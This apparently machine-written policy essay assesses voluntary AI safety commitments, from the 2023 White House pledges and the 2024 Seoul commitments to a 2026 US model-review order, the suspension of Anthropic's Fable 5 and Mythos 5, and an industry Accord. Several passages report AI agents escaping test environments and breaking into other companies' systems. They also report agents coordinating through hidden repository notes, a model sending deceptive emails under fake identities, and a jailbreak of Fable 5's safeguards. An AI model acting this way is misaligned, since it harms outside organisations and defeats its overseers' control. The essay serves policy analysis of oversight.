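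Most of the bargaining happens before the meeting. Someone in government or at a company writes a draft, each company's lawyers send back changes, and officials combine them into one text. The chief executives usually attend only to approve it.

Whoever writes the first draft has an advantage, because everyone else has to argue for each change. Governments rarely publish the drafts, so outsiders can't tell who proposed what in 2023. Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I. safety rules* (2023), an Associated Press story, described the American promises of that July as "brokered" by the administration. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that the developers design such commitments themselves and choose the criteria for judging them. Both accounts may be partly right, since officials can broker a deal made up of things companies already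 planned to do.

Lawyers can usually weaken a promise without deleting it by adding a phrase that leaves the decision to the company. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), a copy of promises that sixteen companies made in Seoul, uses the phrase "as appropriate" four times in eight paragraphs. One paragraph asks companies to consider the results of outside tests "as appropriate", so a company that ignored such a result could still claim to have kept its promise.

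Companies sign partly because signing requires little of them. A developer that already tests its models can promise to keep testing them. Signing also brings good publicity and a say in what officials ask for next, and the developer may hope that legislators will see less need for a strict law.

A joint text can only be as strong as its most reluctant signatory will accept. Suppose officials ask four developers how soon after a release they could publish a safety report. One offers the same day, another two weeks and another a month, but the fourth refuses any deadline. If all four must sign the same text, it will contain no deadline, and the public loses the three dates the other companies offered.

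Officials could avoid this by publishing a short common text with a separate page for each company. The White House did something similar in 2024 with promises about AI-generated sexual images. Meta and Microsoft took on different duties because they run different services, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Separate pages also carry less antitrust risk than a joint promise.

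### Five features of a checkable promise

A checkable commitment answers five questions.

1. **Who will act?** "The industry" can't miss a deadline, but a named company can. It helps to name the responsible post inside the company too.
2. **What will they do?** An outsider with the right documents should be able to tell whether they did it.
3. **By when?** A company can never be late with a promise that has no date.
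4. **Who verifies it?** The best person is someone who can see the company's records and whom the company can't dismiss.
5. **What follows if the company misses it?** A company can agree beforehand to publish an explanation or pay for an outside review.

One of the July 2023 promises was to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about dangerous capabilities and other risks. A company could keep that promise by holding a single phone call. An invented version with all five features might read:

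> If a test shows that one of our models can break into widely used software without human help, our head of security will report the result to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation within three working days, and before anyone outside the company can use the model. This applies to all tests from 1 March. Twice a year, the centre's staff will compare our reports with our test records and publish whether we reported on time. If we missed a report, we will publish the reason within 14 days and pay for an outside review of our testing.

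The new version is much narrower. For example, it does not cover biological weapons, and a company could avoid reporting a model that needed a little human help. Officials would need several such promises to replace the original sentence, and would have to update them as models changed. Some companies would refuse to sign, but officials would at least learn which part they objected to.

A precise promise may also be easier to enforce indirectly, because the Federal Trade Commission could build a deception case more easily on a missed deadline than on a general promise to advance privacy.

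### Washington, May to September 2023

On 4 May 2023, Vice President Harris questioned four chief executives about openness, testing and security: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. President Biden dropped by the meeting. According to the White House readout, officials also asked the companies to follow two voluntary documents the government had already published, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the AI Risk Management Framework.

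Several developers had agreed to let the public test their models in August at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, The Hindu reported. The White House named Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Hugging Face and Stability AI. This was the easiest to check of the promises announced that day, because it specified the companies, the action and the month, and anyone at the convention could see whether the models were there. The test went ahead with more than 2,000 participants. Heather Frase, a researcher at Georgetown University, had warned that a one-time event might be less thorough than a prolonged audit.

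On 21 July, eleven weeks after the May meeting, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments, which the White House published in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The commitments covered all three topics from the meeting, but that does not prove the meeting led to them.

Two of the commitments were about safety. The companies would have their own staff and outside experts attack their models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), and would work toward sharing information about risks. Two more were about security. The companies would protect the weights of unreleased models (the parameters a thief would need to copy a model) and reward outsiders who reported flaws.

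The other four were meant to earn public trust. The companies promised to develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on what their models could and could not do, prioritize research on harms to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The table tests three of the eight against the five features.

| Promise | Who | What | By when | Who verifies | If missed |
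|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a report on each significant new model | Each signatory | Fairly clear: safety tests, limitations and effects on society | No date | Nobody assigned, but anyone can see whether a report exists | Nothing |
| Protect unreleased model weights | Each signatory | Partly clear: restrict access and set up a programme to detect disloyal staff | No date | Nobody assigned, and outsiders can't look | Nothing |
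| Support safety teams, advance privacy and protect children | Each signatory | Unclear | No date | Nobody assigned | Nothing |

The promise to publish reports is the best of the three because a missing report is easy to notice. But it has no stated deadline, so a company that published its report a year after releasing the model would not be late.

The promises were also too narrow. July promises that mentioned particular models applied only to those more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4. A developer could therefore release a slightly weaker model without testing it. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own best one. This covered developers that were behind the leaders, but still left out smaller and cheaper models. Apple signed in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen companies.

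### From London to Seoul

On 24 May 2023, three weeks after Harris's first meeting, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They discussed risks ranging from disinformation to human extinction, and "voluntary actions that labs are considering", according to the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). The chief executives agreed to work closely with a new government taskforce, which had £100 million in initial funding. This agreement was also vague, but the taskforce, which later became the AI Security Institute, soon gave the British government its own testers.

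In November 2023 Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies beforehand, and several did. At the summit, 29 governments (counting the European Union as one) signed a declaration on studying the risks together. Several developers also agreed that governments should help test new models before and after release.

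At the next summit, which Britain and South Korea hosted in May 2024, sixteen companies made more detailed promises. Each agreed to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it would find and limit severe risks, before a summit in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

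The signatories also affirmed eight practices that closely matched the White House list. This extended the American promises to companies such as Samsung, Mistral AI of France and Zhipu.ai of China, none of which had signed in Washington.

Unlike the White House text, the Seoul text set a deadline, and anyone could check whether a framework existed. But each company chose its own thresholds, so it could keep the promise by setting them very high. The text also didn't name anyone to verify compliance or set any consequence for breaking the promise. Companies only had to explain how, "if at all", outsiders were involved in judging their risks.

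### What researchers found

Wang and colleagues split the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest with the whole team. The team blamed much of the disagreement on the commitments' ambiguous wording.

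The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple lowest, with 13%. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, so it had less time to publish anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were closer to what the first group already did. If so, a company could keep its promises and score highly without changing what it did.

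The signatories scored lowest on protecting model weights. The paper gives two averages for this area, 17% and 23%, apparently because its text lists Palantir among eleven companies with no points while its table of scores gives Palantir full marks. Either way, most signatories had published no evidence of how they guarded their models.

Companies scored highest on average for marking AI-generated content, at 92%, but half of them got points because they made no sound or image models and so had nothing to mark. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. No company got the point for helping citizens to understand AI.

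Companies sometimes judged themselves more generously than Wang and colleagues did. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who find security flaws as proof that it had kept one commitment, but the researchers gave the company no point because it had not stated that the scheme covered its AI systems.

Compliance with the Seoul promises was also patchy. When the deadline passed in February 2025, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most signatories, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had fallen short on at least one part of their promises. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, shows that twelve companies have published frameworks, ten of which were among the original sixteen signatories. The other six signatories, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi,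 are not on the list.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the contents of those twelve documents against 65 criteria, mostly adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The benchmark is harsh for an industry that has been writing such documents for only a few years, but companies could do much better without inventing anything. A company that copied the best practice among its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54%.

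Many frameworks had the same weakness as the texts signed at the summits. Companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, and often did not make clear who would make the final decision. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Some also weakened their promises in later versions without giving the reasons that the Seoul text required.

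Wang and colleagues compared companies' published conduct with a rather undemanding promise, while Stelling and colleagues measured how demanding each company's own promises are. Anthropic's scores of 80% in the first study and 34% in the second therefore do not reflect a decline in its reliability.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, claiming that it beat its competitors by "meaningful margins". It published no safety report with the model. Google's head of product for Gemini explained on 3 April that the release was "experimental" and that the company had already run safety tests. But TIME reported that Google had by then opened the model to hundreds of millions of free users.

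Google published a short report, called a model card, on 16 April, 22 days after the release. On 28 April it added a 17-page document with test results, in which it concluded that the model had become significantly better at hacking, among other things, but was not yet dangerous. Google mentioned outside testers in this document but did not name them.

Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google in a letter on 29 August of breaking the Seoul commitments. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, published the letter. According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025), the parliamentarians asked Google to treat a model as released as soon as the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name its outside testers and the dates of their tests.

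Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that the UK AI Security Institute and others had tested the model. It told TIME that the other testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But it also said it had given the model to the UK institute only after the March release.

Google has a reasonable defence against the charge of lateness, because the Seoul text required companies to assess risks before release but set no date for publishing the results. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* accuses Google of violating only the spirit of that part of the text.

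The complaint about outside testers is stronger. Google had promised to explain how governments and others were involved in assessing its models, but in April it would not answer Fortune's direct questions about the UK institute. It gave the explanation five months after the release, when a critical letter was about to be published.

Google's competitors also published safety reports late or not at all. OpenAI published the report for its research tool Deep Research 22 days after release, the same delay as Google's. It published none for GPT-4.1, arguing that the model was "not a frontier model" because some other OpenAI models did better on many tests. xAI released Grok 4 in July and had not published a safety report for it when the parliamentarians wrote their letter.

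Most of these arguments were about what "release" or "frontier" meant, or how long a company could wait. Officials could have settled them in advance with one sentence requiring a report on the first day any member of the public can use a model, whatever the company calls it.

### What outsiders can't see

Wang and colleagues gave a zero when they found no public proof that a company had done something, but a company may do much more than it publishes. OpenAI got no point for having a programme to detect disloyal employees, though it may well have one. The White House commitments did not require companies to publish proof of what they did, apart from the promise to publish reports, and a detailed account of how a company guards its model weights could help someone steal them.

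Scores based on publications can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company did other things that undermined it. They credited Meta with protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. A company may also publish a good policy that its staff ignore.

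An independent inspector could reduce both errors. She could check the list of people who can access a model's weights against their job descriptions, watch a test of the company's alarms, and publish only whether the company passed. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares four ways of governing AI models once they are in use and rates industry self-regulation the weakest. One reason is that some methods of proving good conduct need a trusted outsider to vouch for the result, and companies that regulate themselves don't have one.

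Researchers also rarely know what a company would have done without its promise. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after signing to show what they did about each commitment, including what they changed because of it. A report written by the company would still need checking, but it would give the checker a starting point.

### Did the promises prepare the law or delay it?

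The White House presented the July 2023 commitments as "only a first step" towards binding rules. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thought they might become a framework for later government action (*White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, 2023).

This partly happened with the Seoul frameworks. Developers of the most powerful models can show they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. California's law SB-53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Legislators could ask for such documents more easily because companies had already shown they could write them.

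The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before developers made these promises, so the promises did not start the legislation in Europe. *LAAF* (2026), a review of AI accountability rules, describes a general shift from voluntary discussion to binding obligations between 2022 and 2026, but that order does not show that the discussion caused the obligations.

Critics argue that voluntary promises delay laws by making the problem look as if it has been dealt with. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, said during the Gemini dispute that voluntary commitments were "just not working" and called for "real regulation". Tech Monitor reported that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany them.

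The United States still has no general federal AI law, more than three years after the White House promised to pursue one. But Congress has failed for much longer to pass a general privacy law, so it may well have failed to pass an AI law even if companies had made no voluntary promises. In Britain, Peter Kyle said during the 2024 election campaign that he would require leading developers to share their safety tests. By February 2025 Kyle was technology secretary and the government had delayed its plans to regulate AI, reportedly to stay closer to the Trump administration's hands-off approach, not because it was satisfied with the companies' promises.

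There is therefore better evidence that the promises prepared the way for later law than that they delayed it, though most of it comes from places where legislators already wanted to act. The new laws are also vague in some of the same ways as the promises. Stelling and colleagues point out that SB-53 leaves it legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework. A cautious lawyer might advise a developer to promise less, because a company that writes "we will pause" is easier to fine than one that writes "we may consider pausing". Legislators could prevent this by specifying the minimum that a framework must contain.

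The 2023 commitments have never formally ended. The companies intended them to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force, and President Trump did not undo them when he rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. But the text is now in an online archive of the Biden White House, and the Trump administration negotiated a new text, the Accord, in 2026. Officials who want a promise to lead to a law could give it an expiry date, so that the companies have to renew it in public or legislators have to replace it.

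## Turning meetings into a standing procedure: the United States from June to December 2026

During 2026 the Trump administration turned separate meetings with developers into a procedure for reviewing new models. By December the procedure included classified tests, a task force and a few deadlines. But officials have kept the main rules secret, and no law requires developers to take part.

### The executive order of 2 June

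The order followed a meeting on 19 May, when the Office of the National Cyber Director briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Reflection AI and other companies on the plan, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. The May draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a new model, and some industry officials pushed for 14, BGR reported. The version Trump signed allowed 30 days.

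The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". In the same period, they had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Through it, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government early access, and help officials choose the trusted partners who would get the model next.

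A covered frontier model is therefore any model that the director of the NSA designates on the basis of those tests. The order sets no threshold for test scores or computing power that would let a developer work out for itself whether its model is covered. Only cyber capability counts, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not be grounds for covering a model.

There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to score just below the threshold, and a hostile government could learn what American intelligence agencies worry about. But these reasons don't apply to procedural rules, such as which office a developer should call.

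Under the order, the government may have a model for up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The Indian Express reported this correctly, but CNN counted the 30 days back from the public release.

The difference can be large. If a developer gives a model to partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 December, officials could have it from 1 September under the order, three months before the public. On CNN's reading, they would get it on 1 November, a month after the partners. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could hand over a model for two days, and the order does not oblige it to wait for the results.

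Trump also specified that this part of the order did not authorise compulsory licences for releasing models. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contrasted this approach with the "top-down" regulation of the Biden years. Trump's Commerce Secretary imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic ten days later.

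### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing. According to a Reuters report in Dawn, Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government beforehand, and a person close to the company said officials had approved its release.

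At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobeying. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched off both models for everyone.

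Lutnick justified the letter by saying that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. It came after officials learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

Anthropic objected the same evening, arguing in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that other public models could find the same flaws. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from large firms such as Nvidia and Adobe, also signed an open letter asking for the restrictions to be lifted.

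The Commerce Department had used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell a single company in confidence that the company needs an export licence (Harvard Law Review). Other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that no such review was required (S&P Global, 2026).

The department's legal power to do this was doubtful. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, pointed out that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that giving customers remote access to software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

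On 26 June Lutnick let about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, 18 days after they began.

Anthropic thought the government had misunderstood the evidence. At a meeting, it could have said so and kept selling the model, but because the government issued an order, it complied before arguing its case. Officials need the power to issue such orders when they believe a model is already doing serious harm.

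But the order did more damage than a negotiated restriction might have. It cut off American companies that used Mythos 5 to defend their systems. It also affected the NSA, which was using the model too, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). If officials wanted to keep out only foreigners, they could have first asked Anthropic whether it could do that.

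Officials then needed meetings to end the suspension. Anthropic's technical staff talked to them almost every day, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross joined a session at the Commerce Department on 15 June. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. According to Anthropic, government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

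Lutnick wrote in his withdrawal letter that Anthropic had committed to look for security risks and address them, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Neither side has published the detailed terms. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the licence back if Anthropic broke its commitments, but he set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

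Spencer Fane saw a striking tension between the suspension and Trump's assurance that there would be no compulsory licences. On a strict reading the two are consistent, because the assurance covers only what that section of the June order authorises, and Lutnick relied on a 2018 export law. Still, any developer deciding whether to join the voluntary framework in August had just seen that the government could act against a company without warning.

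### The meeting of 4 August

The 60 days ended on Saturday 1 August. By then three of the companies most affected, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had commented on a draft of the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI said he had reviewed a draft without proposing specific changes. Officials then brought a larger group to the White House on Tuesday 4 August.

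Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and several smaller companies also attended (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The companies agreed to the proposed arrangement, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). The administration did not publish the arrangement, so accounts of its terms come mostly from unnamed people who attended or heard about the meeting.

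The framework reportedly covers models that are closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose risks to national security. Nobody had clearly defined the last two conditions. Officials from several agencies would review each model, and they asked for versions as close as possible to the planned release. This lets them test what people will actually use, but it leaves the developer little time to fix any problems before launch.

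During the review, a submitted model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed records of who used it, and the developer's own employees would have limited access. Nolan noted that earlier proposals had often overlooked companies' internal use of unreleased models, and that an unreleased OpenAI model had played a part in that summer's hacks. This makes the restriction sensible, but a developer that uses its newest model to write software would lose that help for up to 30 days, which gives it a reason to submit the model late or for only a short time.

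The June order did not distinguish between closed and open-weight models. Officials excluded open-weight models when they wrote the framework, according to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). According to TAG24's *Trump administration to review "closed" AI models before release*, they probably wanted to help American companies compete with Chinese developers, many of which publish open-weight models.

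A voluntary review would not have reached the Chinese models anyway, because it works only on companies that want the American government's goodwill. A source told Axios that "China doesn't care about that" (Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026)). But this is a weak reason for leaving out the open-weight models that American companies such as Meta and Nvidia develop. Early testing matters most for these models, because their developers can't add a filter after release the way Anthropic did with Fable 5.

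Officials seem to have recognised the gap. They told the companies on 4 August that they were considering adding open-weight models to the framework, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP: Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*. Some smaller developers worried that if they were left out, customers might prefer closed models that looked "government-approved".

### Objections to the framework

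Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, called the decision to keep the framework private "baffling". Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants stronger AI rules, argued that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only technology companies know its contents. The order required secrecy for the tests and the threshold but not for the framework as a whole. A White House official acknowledged this to Axios but said the administration didn't have to publicize everything unclassified.

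Other critics objected that the process had no basis in law. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, wrote that the United States still lacked a "statutory, predictable process" for evaluating the security of frontier models. He added that a voluntary framework for closed models left a few companies with all the uncertainty.

Critics who agree on this point want very different laws. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours light regulation, feared that officials were creating a licensing system behind closed doors. Representative Lori Trahan wanted more oversight, run by a civilian agency, and had co-sponsored a bill to set it up. Anthropic had argued in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as it followed a fair and transparent process set out in law.

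Developers also complained that they couldn't predict how officials would treat a release. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, asked on the eve of the August meeting for a national framework with "defined criteria" and timelines. The previous two months help to explain why:

| Model | Before the release | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Anthropic tested Fable 5 with the government, which reportedly approved it | Lutnick's order came three days after the release and lasted 18 days |
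| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | OpenAI previewed the models to officials and, at their request, gave them first to a small group of partners | OpenAI released GPT-5.6 more widely on 9 July |
| 3.5 Flash Cyber (Google) | Google gave the government early access | No reported restriction |

These models differed in what they could do, so the government may have had good reasons to treat them differently. But it published no criteria, so a developer could not tell whether it owed its treatment to passing a test, better relations with officials or luck. OpenAI accepted the limit on GPT-5.6 as a short-term step but said it did not want such reviews to become the long-term default. Anthropic asked for rules "applied equally across frontier model developers".

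Five weeks after the August meeting, developers still didn't know exactly how to approach the government, who would review their models or which models were covered, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). One source summarised the officials' definition as telling companies they would know when they were making a new frontier model.

### The lunch of 29 September and the Accord

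The June order was about people using models to attack others, but by late September officials also faced the problem of AI agents breaking into other organisations' systems without being told to, as several had done during the summer. OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and later said they had also targeted three other companies. Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own on 30 July.

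Meta followed in August. Its model Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another company's systems during a security test, after Irregular, an outside testing company, accidentally left it with internet access. The UK AI Security Institute also counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its July tests, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The models had created fake identities and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off important safeguards.

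OpenAI's researchers traced the Hugging Face attack to early May, when agents struggling with their tasks began leaving each other notes in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a kind of message board, where the agents shared partial attacks and divided up the work. A team assigned to watch for such behaviour would have had about two months to notice it. The lunch also came a day after the news that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra.

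Sundar Pichai signed the Accord for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Dario Amodei for Anthropic and Elon Musk for xAI. Co-founder Greg Brockman, rather than Altman, signed for OpenAI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*.

Each company committed itself to four layers of control:

1. It will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. This covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems "in unintended ways".
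2. An internal team will check that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will check the same things.
4. An independent committee of the company's board will receive reports from the internal team and the auditor, and make sure that the company acts on them.

The Accord covers much more than the August framework. It applies during training, so it covers models that a company never releases, and it extends to biological and chemical risks. It also includes Meta and Nvidia, with no reported exception for their open-weight models. The public can read the Accord, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quoted most of it.

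But under the Accord the companies supervise themselves. The government gets no access to models and no right to see the auditors' reports, so officials who want either still depend on the framework or on separate agreements. The signatories promised to meet regularly to set industry standards, so they will write the rules they are supposed to follow.

The outside auditor is the most valuable part, because developers have mostly judged their own safety work. However, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out, the Accord does not appoint a common auditor or set a testing method. A company can therefore choose a firm that it finds easy to work with. Auditors of a listed company check its figures against published accounting rules and sign an opinion that investors can read, but the Accord provides for neither published rules nor a public opinion. Irregular's mistake with Meta's model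 also shows that a careless outside tester can create new risks.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but legally it is a voluntary agreement, as Mascellino (2026) noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The phrase may still have some effect, since a chief executive who signed beside the president would find it embarrassing to be the only one without an auditor. But it would do little to stop all six companies from interpreting their promises equally loosely. Zuckerberg welcomed the Accord as "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in the technology.

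The signatories agreed that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. The same day, Trump ordered officials to use the term "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allowed, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. A clear definition could help settle which models the Accord covers.

### The task force

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, gave the companies a fixed group of officials to deal with. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI. The period ends on 12 February 2027 if counted from that day.

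The task force also asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology for a report on three kinds of risk: cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure, biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses, and the control of AI models. The June order was narrower, dealing almost entirely with cyber risks.

At a meeting on 12 November, the task force discussed the lack of a national standard for reporting AI incidents, which Axios had pointed out two months earlier. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief and the task force's vice chair, described progress on such a standard, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). By then, AI companies had often disclosed breakouts weeks or months after they happened, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

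The task force also discussed how to get banks, energy companies and other essential businesses to report attacks without fear of being sued. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already protects companies that share information about digital threats, but it was due to expire in December. Only Congress can extend it, so the task force could not solve this problem by meeting with companies.

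### The dates agreed on 3 December

On 3 December, 65 days after the lunch, members of the task force met the Accord's signatories to set deadlines. The White House listed SpaceX among the companies in place of xAI, both of which Musk leads. According to CNA, which carried a Reuters report of the White House's statement, the companies accepted the following dates:

- By 31 December 2026, each will form an internal team and hire an external auditor. It will also announce a process for putting its internal controls into effect, including controls to keep models from accessing other systems in unexpected ways.
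- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum standards for those controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review whether the company is complying with the Accord.

The White House wrote that the companies had "committed" to the minimum standards, but only that they "will aim" to hold the board review on time, so a company whose committee meets in March could say that it had tried to meet the deadline.

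The table applies the five features of a checkable commitment to the Accord as signed and again after the December meeting.

| Feature | As signed, 29 September | After 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Who will act? | Six named companies, each with an internal team and a board committee | The same; no individual executive named |
| What will they do? | Four layers of control, described in general words such as "robust" | Clearer first steps, but the minimum standards still have to be written |
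| By when? | No dates | 31 December for the team, the auditor and the announced process; 31 January for the standards and, as an aim, the board review |
| Who verifies it? | An outside auditor and a board committee, both chosen by the company | The same, with a date for hiring the auditor but none for its first report |
| What follows if they miss it? | Nothing | Nothing |

The dates improve on the Accord as signed, which set no deadlines. From 1 January, anyone can check whether each of the six companies has announced its process for internal controls, and a journalist can ask all of them to name their auditors. The board review also makes someone at each company responsible for asking whether it has kept its commitments.

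Somewhat oddly, companies must hire their auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards, so an auditor who starts on time will at first have no agreed standard to check against. This could be useful if the auditors help to write the standards. But a company could also write standards it already meets and then pay an auditor to confirm that it meets them.

A company could also meet the deadline without having been audited, by signing a contract on 31 December that gives the auditor a week with some documents. Officials could prevent this by asking for a date for the first audit and a short public summary of its result. The summary would cover what the auditor examined, what the company refused to show, and whether the controls worked. It would not have to describe how the controls work.

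The Accord still has no consequence for a company that breaks its promises. The government attached one to Anthropic's commitments in June, but it would be a bad model for the Accord because Lutnick alone would decide whether Anthropic had broken terms that the public can't read. A milder consequence would probably work better. The six companies could agree that any company that misses a deadline will publicly explain why within two weeks, and that the White House will list on one page what each company has done.

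None of the deadlines reported from 3 December covered incident reporting. A company could therefore meet them all and still wait two months to disclose that its agents had broken into somebody's network, as happened in the summer.

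## Holding officials and companies to account for private meetings

Anyone can check the deadlines of 3 December 2026 because the White House chose to publish them. It had kept the August framework private and could probably have kept these private too. Critics of these meetings have four main complaints: the public can't see what happens, companies help write their own rules, officials favour some companies over others, and nobody answers for mistakes.

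### The case for meeting in private

The best argument for a closed meeting is that people admit more when nobody outside is listening. A bank's chief executive might tell the Treasury Secretary that his engineers need six weeks to patch the payment system. If he said so at a public hearing, attackers would know which system to target and depositors might move their money.

The Federal Reserve provides some evidence of how publishing records after a delay affects meetings. In 1993 members of its interest-rate committee learned that staff had kept transcripts of their meetings, and the Fed agreed to publish them after five years. The economists Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members then became less willing to voice disagreement. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat later found that publication made newer members more conformist but also better prepared, and judged the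 second effect to be larger. Delayed publication therefore makes members somewhat less candid but may improve the discussion.

Closed meetings are also quicker to arrange. An American advisory committee normally has to announce a meeting at least seven days ahead, which is a long time if a developer plans to release a model in ten days. In a closed meeting, officials can also name a program with an unpatched flaw, which would be reckless in public.

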